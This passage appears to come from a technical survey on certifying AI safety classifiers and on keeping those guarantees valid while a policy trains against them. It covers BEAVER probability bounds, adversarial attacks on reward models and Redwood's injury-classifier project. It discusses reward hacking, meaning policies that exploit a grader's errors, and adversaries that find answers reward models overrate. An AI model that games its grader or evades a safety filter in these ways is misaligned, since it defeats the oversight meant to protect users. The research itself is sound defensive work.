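Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, verified boxes around the latent codes of real pictures. They trained the classifier to share a latent space with the generator, so bound propagation could start in that space instead of at the pixels. The table gives the share of test pictures for which they could not prove the correct label throughout the box. Box sizes are percentages of a nominal latent value for each dataset.

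| Classifier's task | 25% box | 50% box | 100% box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise 100 kinds of object | 20% | 51% | 89% |
| Detect pneumonia in chest X-rays | 2% | 12% | 43% |
| Detect glasses as the face turns | 1% | 20% | 48% |
| Detect vegetation on towers as the clouds change | 2% | 14% | 44% |

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also asked people to tell generated X-rays from real ones. People did little better than chance for boxes up to 50 percent, but they were right more than 70 percent of the time at 200 percent. Proofs for the largest boxes therefore partly cover images that no longer look real.

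The true label may also not stay constant inside a box. A separate pneumonia classifier gave the intended label to 85 percent of generated X-rays from the 25 percent box, and to 75 percent from the 100 percent box, though some of these disagreements may be that classifier's own mistakes. In addition, the proof covers latent codes and not the pictures themselves, so a certified picture can still be vulnerable to changes in its pixels. This was true of 96 of the 1,000 tower pictures certified with the smallest box.

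Verification can also be used to restrict what a generator produces. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025) search for boxes in latent space where every latent provably produces an output that meets a specification, then sample only from those boxes. The restricted generator meets the specification with probability 1, without retraining. Their generators plan movements, and the specification is a written formula for what must hold at which times, so no learned classifier is involved.

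If the company used its classifier as the specification, the classifier would provably accept every picture from the restricted generator. Restricting the latents also limits the density ratio, as filtering the outputs of an untrained generator does.

In the driving studies, the generator stands in for a camera, so the proof depends on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the mismatch between them as a limitation of using generators as specifications, and adds that its method can verify only classifiers smaller than ResNet, a standard image network. The company doesn't have the mismatch problem, because users receive the exact pictures its generator makes. The size of its networks is a much greater obstacle. Current image generators have billions of parameters and often run the network many times for one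 picture, whereas the two networks that Mirman and colleagues verified had about 99,000 neurons in total. The company would also have to cover every prompt and repeat the work after each training update.

### Bounding the probability of a bad reply

A language model computes the exact probability of any reply, which allows a different kind of proof. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt has a desired property. A program called an oracle checks whether each finished reply has the property. The oracle can be a text search or a learned classifier, as long as it always gives the same answer for the same reply.

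BEAVER treats the possible replies as a tree, in which each branch adds one token. It keeps a list of unresolved texts and their probabilities:

1. Start with the empty text, which has probability 1.
2. Pick the most probable unresolved text.
3. If the text is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and replace the text with its extensions.
4. If the text is finished, ask the oracle and add the text's probability to the accepted or the rejected total.
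5. Stop when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance.

The accepted, rejected and unresolved probabilities always add up to 1. So no matter when the process stops, the true probability of a good reply is at least the accepted total and at most 1 minus the rejected total.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers a request to list all files, including hidden ones. The oracle rejects any command that contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the path of the password file. The model's first token is `ls` with probability 0.60, `echo` with 0.15, `rm` with 0.12, `chmod` with 0.05 and `cat` with 0.05. The reply ends immediately with probability 0.03. The tolerance is 0.08.

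| Step | Text picked | Probability | Action | Bounds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | 1.00 | extend | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | `ls` | 0.60 | extend | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la` | 0.36 | extend | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | `ls -la`, finished | 0.30 | accept | 0.30 to 1 |
| 5 | `ls`, finished | 0.18 | accept | 0.48 to 1 |
| 6 | `echo` | 0.15 | extend | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | `rm` | 0.12 | extend | 0.48 to 1 |
| 8 | `echo ~` | 0.10 | extend | 0.48 to 1 |
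| 9 | `rm -rf` | 0.10 | extend | 0.48 to 1 |
| 10 | `echo ~`, finished | 0.10 | accept | 0.58 to 1 |
| 11 | `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | extend | 0.58 to 1 |
| 12 | `rm -rf /home`, finished | 0.09 | reject | 0.58 to 0.91 |

Every remaining text has a probability of at most 0.06, so BEAVER stops after eight runs of the model. The unresolved texts have a total probability of 0.33, which is the gap between the bounds. In this example, a reply that contains `rm` or `chmod` stays bad whatever follows. If BEAVER rejected a text as soon as it contained either command, it would save three runs and lower the upper bound to 0.83.

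BEAVER reaches a given tolerance in the fewest runs possible for a method that extends one text per run. An extension is never more probable than the text it extends, so any such method must extend every unfinished text whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined an ordinary test request with instructions designed to provoke a bad reply. A prompt counts as safe if BEAVER proves that the probability of a good reply is at least 90 percent, and as risky if it proves that the probability is lower. The table shows the number of safe, risky and undecided prompts, in that order.

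| Model | Leaking email addresses | Writing insecure code | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 147 / 153 / 0 | 54 / 103 / 143 | 142 / 54 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 151 / 145 / 4 | 59 / 117 / 124 | 1 / 281 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86 / 162 / 52 | 19 / 120 / 161 | 0 / 262 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 124 / 157 / 19 | 57 / 97 / 146 | 74 / 93 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 133 / 151 / 16 | 25 / 155 / 120 | 1 / 279 / 20 |

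On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as did a method that adds up the probabilities of randomly sampled replies, with less than a quarter as many runs of the model. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on code and toxic text. Each bound applies to a single prompt, but computing bounds for a random sample of prompts allows statistical conclusions about the whole collection. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the prompts in the email collection are risky for every model.

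These bounds are far too loose for a company that wants at most one false accept in a million, because a "safe" prompt may still produce a bad reply 10 percent of the time. To save computing time, BEAVER discards very unlikely tokens and counts their probability as unresolved. The discarded probability averages 2.4 percent for code and 1.8 percent for toxic text, so at these settings the method usually can't prove that the rate of bad replies is below about 2 percent.

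Lowering the tolerance narrows the gap slowly. For Qwen3-4B on code, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap from 0.39 to 0.15 but raised the average number of runs per prompt from about 220 to more than 6,100.

Longer replies are a greater problem. The replies in these tests had at most 16 or 32 tokens. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 tokens and has ten equally likely choices at each position. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER runs the model 111 times and stops after the third token, before completing any reply, so its bounds are still 0 and 1.

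The tree of possible outputs is even longer for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and verified only the short answer that follows it. They tested two such models, and when the reasoning contained draft code with no detected flaw, the final answer was still provably risky in 22 percent of cases for one model and 49 percent for the other. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped just before the line where the flaw would appear.

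In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues search the same kind of tree for harmful replies only. They steer the search with a direction in the model's internal activations that tends to lead to harm. The total probability of the harmful replies they find is a valid lower bound on the probability of harm, even if the steering is poor. The method can therefore prove that a chatbot is unsafe on a prompt, but not that it is safe. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) notes the same limitation for its own partial search, where finding no violation doesn't prove that none exists.

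### Proving agreement with the classifier

Suppose the company uses its own safety classifier as BEAVER's oracle and proves that the classifier accepts 99.9 percent of the chatbot's replies, weighted by probability. Training raised this same quantity. A chatbot that had learned to produce only false accepts would get an equally good proof. Joint verification of a generator and a classifier has the same weakness. Mirman and colleagues note that their method can check the "mutual consistency" of two networks when neither is trustworthy, but two networks can agree and both be wrong.

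The covering proposition avoids this problem because people check the true label at every covering point. BEAVER and joint verification instead use the classifier's own label, or a known label that the company's generator doesn't supply. This makes the proof feasible but removes the only premise that connects the classifier to actual safety.

Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the oracle, which for toxic text is a learned classifier called Detoxify. They argue that ordinary benchmarks use the same oracles, so an unreliable oracle would make all benchmarking unreliable. This is a fair defence of their experiments, because they did not train the models against the oracle. But the company trained its chatbot against the classifier, so it should expect the chatbot to produce outputs that the classifier mislabels more often than a model not trained against it would.

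BEAVER would be more useful to the company with a different oracle. The oracle could combine the classifier with a more careful judge that played no part in training, and count a reply as bad if the classifier accepts it and the judge rejects it. The upper bound on bad replies would then limit false accepts, but only as far as the judge is right. A judge too slow for everyday use would still work, because BEAVER needs it only during verification. The bounds would be as loose as before for long replies.

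### Regions built from known harmful prompts

Another way to bring in human judgement is to start from examples that people have labelled harmful and prove that the classifier catches everything like them. This corresponds to the rejected balls in the covering argument. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried this for guardrail classifiers, which screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. A high score means that the classifier classifies the text as harmful.

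Each classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, its activations, and the last layer computes the score from them. Kezins and colleagues collected the activations of 10,000 toxic prompts and drew boxes around them. Interval bounds are exact for a single layer of this kind, so one pass through the weights gives the lowest score in a box. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier provably flags every point in the box.

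The proof failed for all three classifiers. With either one large box or several smaller ones, and at both thresholds, the boxes always contained a counterexample that the classifier would let through. This is partly because a box's worst corner combines the most extreme value of every activation, and no real text may come close to that combination. But the classifiers also made real errors inside the boxes, where some toxic prompts had scores as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below the thresholds.

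Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with mixtures of Gaussian distributions fitted to the same activations, and computed how much of the fitted probability the classifier would flag. The results were 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. With a threshold low enough to catch every harmful prompt in a small test set, the results were 98, 80 and 100 percent, respectively. But at that threshold, BERT also flagged 59 of 100 harmless prompts, and GPT-2 flagged 83.

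All of these figures describe fitted shapes, and new harmful prompts may fall outside them. A single box for Llama contained only 23 percent of the harmful prompts held back for testing. The proofs also cover only the last layer, so they don't show which texts the earlier layers map into a region. Nobody can turn a counterexample back into text, and it may match no real text, so the company couldn't simply add it to the training data.

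### Shortening the list of cases

The methods in this section all deal with the same trade-off, which appears when we compare searching for a failure with proving that none exists. An adversary searches for an unsafe output that the policy can produce and the classifier accepts. Finding one shows that the classifier can fail. If none exists, the obvious proof is a list of every output the policy can produce, with evidence that each is either safe or rejected by the classifier. This list, which in optimization terms is the dual of the adversary's search, is exponentially long.

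Verification shortens the list by assuming a stronger adversary. Interval bounds, for example, let the adversary choose each neuron's value in a layer independently, within that neuron's interval. Real pictures can't produce every such combination, because the neurons' values depend on one another. If this adversary can't get an unsafe output accepted, no real unsafe output will be accepted. The proof needs only two numbers for each neuron, or about 200,000 numbers for the face networks with 32 latents, compared with $10^{32}$ cells in the earlier count.

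However, the stronger adversary may win with something no policy can produce, such as the average of two faces or the corner of a box of activations. The proof then fails even if the policy is safe. A company therefore wants an adversary strong enough for a short proof, but not so strong that it always wins.

Training can make the proof easier. A property that holds by a wide margin can be proved even with loose bounds, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained their classifiers with this in mind. The company can also choose a less demanding property. For example, it is probably easier to prove that a chatbot never gives catastrophic advice than that every answer is good.

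The specification is a harder problem, because a proof needs a definition of harm that a computer can evaluate. The company could train a slow, careful model of its human judges and prove that the fast classifier agrees with it. The fast classifier would repeat any errors in the slow model, but the slow model could be much more accurate than one that has to respond to every user. Alternatively, the company could start with a narrow range of questions for which people trust the specification, then use each verified model to help judge a slightly wider range.

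A more speculative idea needs no formal definition of harm. The company would extend its harm checker to also evaluate the impossible objects available to the stronger adversary, such as a region of activations. It would then train an adversary to search for anything the extended checker classifies as catastrophic. A failed search would be evidence of safety, but it would be harder to interpret than an ordinary proof.

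All of these proposals may need far more judgements than training does, because a proof has to account for cases that training never samples. That would be impractical if a person had to make each judgement. The extra work could be modest if the property is easy to satisfy and the task takes most of the model's capacity, but nobody has shown this for a safety classifier of practical size.

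## Keeping the guarantee valid while the policy learns

A proof about a generator applies only to the weights the engineer analysed. Each training update changes those weights, which changes the pictures the generator can make. Training also tends to make the classifier's false accepts more common. Suppose 1 percent of accepted pictures are harmful at first, and their slightly higher scores cause each update to raise their odds relative to the other accepted pictures by 1 percent. After 500 updates, the odds have grown by a factor of about 145 ($1.01^{500}$), and 59 percent of accepted pictures are harmful.

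The company can retrain the classifier on the new errors. That fixes some of them, but none of the proofs about the old classifier apply to the new one.

| Result | After a policy update | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates at the anchors | still valid | recompute |
| Share of outputs inside certified balls | measure again | measure again |
| Minimum margin for global robustness | still valid | recompute |
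| Rate of false accepts under the saved copy | still valid | measure again |
| Density-ratio limit, checked on every output | still valid | still valid |
| Cover of the reachable set | rebuild | recheck the rejected balls |
| Bounds on the probability of a bad reply | recompute | recompute if the classifier is the oracle |

### The recertification loop

A company that wants to keep training has to repeat the following steps:

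1. Train the policy against a fixed classifier for a limited number of updates, then stop.
2. Sample new outputs and have people label the ones the classifier accepts.
3. Set some of these labels aside, add the rest to all the earlier labels, and retrain the classifier.
4. Recompute the certificates and the acceptance threshold, and use the labels set aside to check whether the classifier now rejects its old errors.
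5. Return the policy to an earlier copy and train it against the new classifier.

The labels from step 2 describe the outputs of the policy as it was before step 5. The policy that comes out of step 5 produces different outputs, so the measurements are always one round behind. Before deployment, the company therefore has to freeze both networks and label a fresh sample of outputs that it never uses for training.

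How much computation step 4 takes depends on the certificate. With a Lipschitz bound, the engineer computes a new constant and does one division per anchor. With smoothing, the engineer runs the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each anchor, which for 10,000 anchors is a billion runs per round.

Repeating a statistical test also raises the chance of error. If each of twenty rounds ends with a bound at 95 percent confidence and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 64 percent. The company can keep the total risk at 5 percent by allowing a 0.25 percent risk per round, which doubles the number of error-free labels it needs each time.

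The company can keep some old measurements by delivering only outputs that both the old and the new classifier accept. The set of false accepts then cannot grow, so an upper bound measured with the old classifier still holds. However, the system also rejects every good output that either classifier rejects.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a version of this loop without the certificates. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A fixed model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human judges. In each of four rounds, this model compared pairs of new answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then fitted a reward model to those comparisons and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

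In the first round, the judge's average score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, with the policy restarted from its original copy each time, the score stayed positive even beyond that point. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far helped most. For most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every setting.

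Without the restart, the policy continued from where the last round had left it, overoptimized in the second round, and never recovered. Its average true reward didn't exceed zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which leaves few different answers for a better reward model to compare. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights worked better, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

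Over the rounds, the reward model's average score came closer to the judge's, but at high KL divergence the two distributions of scores moved apart again in every round. A company worried about rare harmful outputs should care more about the distributions than the averages. The experiment also leaves out the mistakes that human judges make and a policy can learn to exploit, because the simulated judge defines the true reward and its labels are therefore correct by construction.

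### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

In this loop, the classifier learns about an error only after training has already reinforced it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for the errors first, by training a separate policy as an adversary. The adversary needs two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, its reward is

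$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt, and the constant $C$ ensures that the reward is always lower in the second case than in the first. The adversary therefore has to produce answers that the target scores above this average. After that, it gains most by lowering the second model's score, because $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12. The procedure keeps only answers for which the gap between the two models' scores exceeds the gap for ordinary answers by at least 1.96 standard deviations, and these are usually both unfamiliar and bad.

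Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and had four people compare the resulting answers with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversary's answer higher but people preferred the ordinary one. Attacks succeeded in 100 percent of the sampled pairs for the 27-billion-parameter model, 83 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model and 79 percent for the 340-billion-parameter model. Training a policy for too long against the same models produced the same result in 18 to 24 percent of pairs. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

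An AI judge confirmed only 24 percent of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, although the judge counted a preference only if it held in both orders of presentation. A company that replaces its human labellers with a model could miss many of these errors.

For the retraining experiments, Bukharin and colleagues used smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data without human labelling, each with an ordinary answer as the winner and an adversarial one as the loser, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained against the hardened reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, but the best policy was only slightly better than before. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

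Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the adversary's answers are too similar. The method also can't find an answer that both reward models overrate, because a high score from the second model lowers the adversary's reward. So when the attack stops working, the classifier may still have errors that a different search would find.

### The injury classifier

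An older project by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows how easily this can happen. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter the output of a story generator. The generator read three sentences and wrote a fourth, which the classifier had to reject if it introduced or worsened an injury. They set the threshold strictly enough to reject a third of all sentences, with almost no effect on story quality. The filter cut the share of injurious sentences from 2.4 percent to about 0.003 percent, an estimate based on two failures in a test set of 100,033.

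The first classifier achieved that figure before any adversarial training. Contractors then wrote about 1,500 sentences that fooled it, and a language model paraphrased these into 12,500 more. Contractors produced another 4,900 with a tool that suggested word substitutions. After the classifier was retrained on all of these examples, contractors found new failures half as fast. Its failure rate on ordinary stories was 0.002 percent, too close to the old figure to count as an improvement.

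In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) judged that the project had fallen well short of its goal. Using the same tool, a colleague took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.1 percent. Ziegler suggests several reasons. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, so the classifier never trained on blatant ones, and the team had updated it only once while collecting examples with the final tool. Much of the measured gain may have come from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Ziegler recommends many small rounds of attack and retraining, so that attackers can't keep reusing a trick that works.

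Ziegler and colleagues resampled until a sentence passed the classifier, rather than training the generator against it. Resampling makes each accepted sentence only 1.5 times as likely as before, but training against the classifier could undo most of the filter's benefit. False accepts made up about 0.002 percent of the unfiltered generator's output, so a policy with a density ratio of up to 1,000 relative to that generator could produce them 2 percent of the time, nearly as often as the generator wrote injuries without a filter.

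### Classifiers that read the policy's own embeddings

Some safety classifiers use the embeddings of the chatbot they monitor as input, because this takes less compute than running a second large model. Every update to the chatbot then changes the classifier's input, even if the classifier itself hasn't changed.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this situation in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026). They trained simple linear classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two language models, then added noise to the embeddings while keeping the classifiers fixed. Without noise, the classifiers ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 85 to 90 percent of the time. With noise of standard deviation 0.028, this fell to 50 percent, which is chance. Average confidence fell only from 85 to 73 percent, and 72 percent of the errors had confidence above 80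 percent. A company that monitored only confidence could easily miss such a failure.

These results probably exaggerate the danger of a typical update, because the noise may be much larger than Sahoo and colleagues describe. They equate noise of size 0.02 with a rotation of about one degree. But if the noise is independent in each of 896 coordinates, as their formula for Gaussian drift states, its total length is about 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by roughly 31 degrees. They also didn't test a real model update, which would shift embeddings in a more orderly way than random noise. Their advice to retrain the classifier and check it on labelled data after every update is still sound, because nobody can assume that a given update is harmless.

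If an anchor's embedding has a certified radius of $r$ and an update to the chatbot moves that embedding by a distance $m$ smaller than $r$, the classifier must give the anchor the same label as before. A certified radius of at least $r-m$ remains around the new position. The engineer can check whether $m$ is smaller than $r$ for every anchor by running the old and new chatbots on the same texts, which requires no new labels. The check doesn't cover new replies. The company can prevent updates from moving the embeddings at all by giving the classifier its own frozen embedding model, but it must then run that model on every reply.

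### A certificate recomputed at every update

SignCert-PO, the training method by Ono and colleagues, avoids stale certificates by computing a new one for each reply in each training batch. The certificate's radius is the size of the smallest change to the weights of the reward model's last layer that could reverse the decision to reinforce or discourage that reply.

The formula for the radius holds because the last layer is linear. With weights $w$, a reply's score differs from its group's average by $A_j = w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$. Changing $w$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$ changes $A_j$ by at most $\epsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$, so its sign can't change while $\epsilon$ is below the radius $\Delta_j$. The method multiplies each reply's contribution to the update by

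$$\rho_j = 1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a reply with a radius of 1 keeps 80 percent of its weight, and one with a radius of 0.25 keeps 20 percent. At a radius of 0.1 the factor is −1, so the method discourages a reply that the reward model would have reinforced. Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ separately for each batch so that a chosen share of replies has a radius below it. In one set of experiments that share was 40 percent, so the method reversed the update for those replies.

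On a summarization task, the smallest policy's win rate against human-written summaries rose from 21 percent with ordinary training to 60 percent with SignCert-PO, as scored by a judge model not used in training. For another small policy, the method made no difference (66 percent, against 67 percent with ordinary training), while a rival method reached 78 percent. The extra computing time was negligible. With a very weak KL penalty, the true reward collapsed with or without the method. Ono and colleagues also used the judge's win rates to choose the settings for every method, which a company without a trustworthy judge couldn't do.

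A large radius doesn't show that the decision is right, because the correct weights may lie outside it. If a harmful reply and a harmless one have the same features, no last-layer weights can separate them. The radius also covers only changes to the weights, not changes to the reply. In the experiments, replies with larger radii tended to keep their sign when noise was added to the input embeddings (a rank correlation of 0.67), but this correlation doesn't guarantee that a particular reply will keep its sign.

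### Training for the worst true reward

Another approach is to treat the classifier as flawed and account for how badly it could mislead the policy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume only that the proxy reward has a known correlation $r$ with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy. Many possible true rewards satisfy this assumption, so they train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them, which is a max-min problem.

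The worst case has a formula. Scale the proxy $P$ and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then equals $rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Q$, where $Q$ is some function uncorrelated with $P$. The known part rewards the policy for a high proxy score. In the worst case, $Q$ is lowest exactly where the policy has increased an output's probability for reasons unrelated to the proxy score. The result is

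$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\; r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}.$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ is the average of $(\text{density ratio}-1)^2$ under the reference policy, so it grows quickly when a few outputs become much more likely.

For example, suppose the classifier accepts half of the saved generator's pictures, $P$ is 1 for accepted pictures and −1 for the others, and $r=0.8$. A policy that produces only the accepted pictures, in their original proportions, has $\chi^2=1$, so its true reward must rise by at least 0.8 standard deviations. Another policy produces only a tenth of the accepted pictures, each twenty times as often as before. It gets the same score from the classifier, but its $\chi^2$ is 19, and the bound allows the true reward to fall by as much as 1.75 standard deviations.

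This bound stays valid as the policy learns, provided the classifier and the reference policy stay fixed, but it weakens as the policy moves away from the reference. It gives no guarantee for outputs that the reference policy never produces. Retraining the classifier or choosing a new reference requires measuring $r$ again, which takes labels.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and RLHF with a small reward model. It achieved higher worst-case rewards than an earlier method that penalizes the same kind of movement, and its true rewards were competitive. These worst cases are calculated for an assumed correlation $r$. Since the real correlation was uncertain, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across the tasks. The method also uses another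 neural network to estimate the density ratios it needs. When the earlier method's version of this network received too little training, its policies drifted into situations the reference policy had never visited.

### The dispute over training against a classifier

Some alignment researchers think retraining cannot fix a design in which one AI system tries to get a high score from another. Suppose a planner searches for the plan that a grader rates most highly. A bad plan that the grader overrates serves this goal as well as a good plan with the same rating, so the search favors plans that exploit the grader's mistakes. Considering more plans makes the problem worse. If all plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a standard normal distribution, the top-rated of ten plans is overrated by about 1.5 on average, and the top-rated of a million by about 4.9. On this view, making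 the grader smarter doesn't help enough, because the planner will also get smarter and the two will keep working against each other.

The argument is about what a system tries to do after training. It doesn't apply to graders that only supply rewards during training, because a model rewarded for safe pictures may learn to make them without having any goal that refers to the score. The company's image generator doesn't search over plans, so this exception covers it. But training can exploit a grader's errors even when the model has no such goal. Bukharin and colleagues rewarded their adversary for finding errors, while in many experiments ordinary training found them just by reinforcing whatever scored well. The practical question for the generator is whether people correct errors faster than training finds new ones.

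*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, considers several ways of using a helper model to train or check a main system. For each, it rates how likely the main system is to exploit the helper, based on the researchers' own judgement.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
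|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | medium | high | high |
| AI helpers that assist human judges | medium | high | high |
| Imitating human examples | medium | low | low to medium |
| Imitating a team of copies of the model | high | low | medium |
| Tools used only for auditing | low | medium | low to medium |

The company's arrangement belongs in the first row. An auditing tool is safer because its verdict doesn't feed into the reward, though there is again some pressure to fool the tool if the company keeps adjusting the training until it approves. The essay recommends keeping helpers that aren't needed for training completely separate from it, and using several independent ones. For helpers that do supply the reward, it suggests regularly returning the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the latest helper. This approach tolerates a trick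 that fools the helper once, as long as the same trick doesn't keep working. Wolf and colleagues later found that restarting the policy was the most reliable choice.

Critics of this position reply that a reward model only has to be right, on average, about what the current policy produces, not about every possible input, and that people can keep correcting it as the policy changes. A classifier that is easy to fool then needs more labels, but training can still succeed. They add that larger models have so far needed fewer labels to learn a task, and that commercial pressure will push companies to fix visible errors early. The last point is weaker for a safety classifier, because a false accept that reaches a user may do harm before the company fixes the error.

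Under the density-ratio bound, training in rounds with fresh labels could require far fewer labels than training in one go. Suppose the company wants a policy that makes some outputs a million times more likely than the saved copy does, with false accepts never above 0.1 percent. To train in one go, it must first show that the saved copy produces false accepts less than once in a billion outputs, which takes about three billion error-free labels. It could instead train in six rounds, letting no output become more than ten times as likely in any round. At the start of each round, it then has to show only that the current policy's rate is below 0.01 percent. For 95 percent confidence over all six rounds, this takes about 48,000 error-free labels per round, or 290,000 in total, which is about 800 hours of work at ten seconds per label.

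The saving depends on how well the classifier learns from its mistakes. A round of policy training can raise the rate of false accepts to 0.1 percent, and retraining the classifier has to bring it back below 0.01 percent before the next round can start. At 0.1 percent, a sample of 48,000 outputs contains only about 48 false accepts, and the company needs a second sample to confirm that retraining worked. If training on those 48 examples teaches the classifier to reject the whole family of errors, the loop can continue. If each error needs its own correction, the company could need more labels than it can obtain. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and in Redwood's project, retraining didn't measurably reduce failures on ordinary stories. These results give little reason to count on a tenfold reduction six times in a row.
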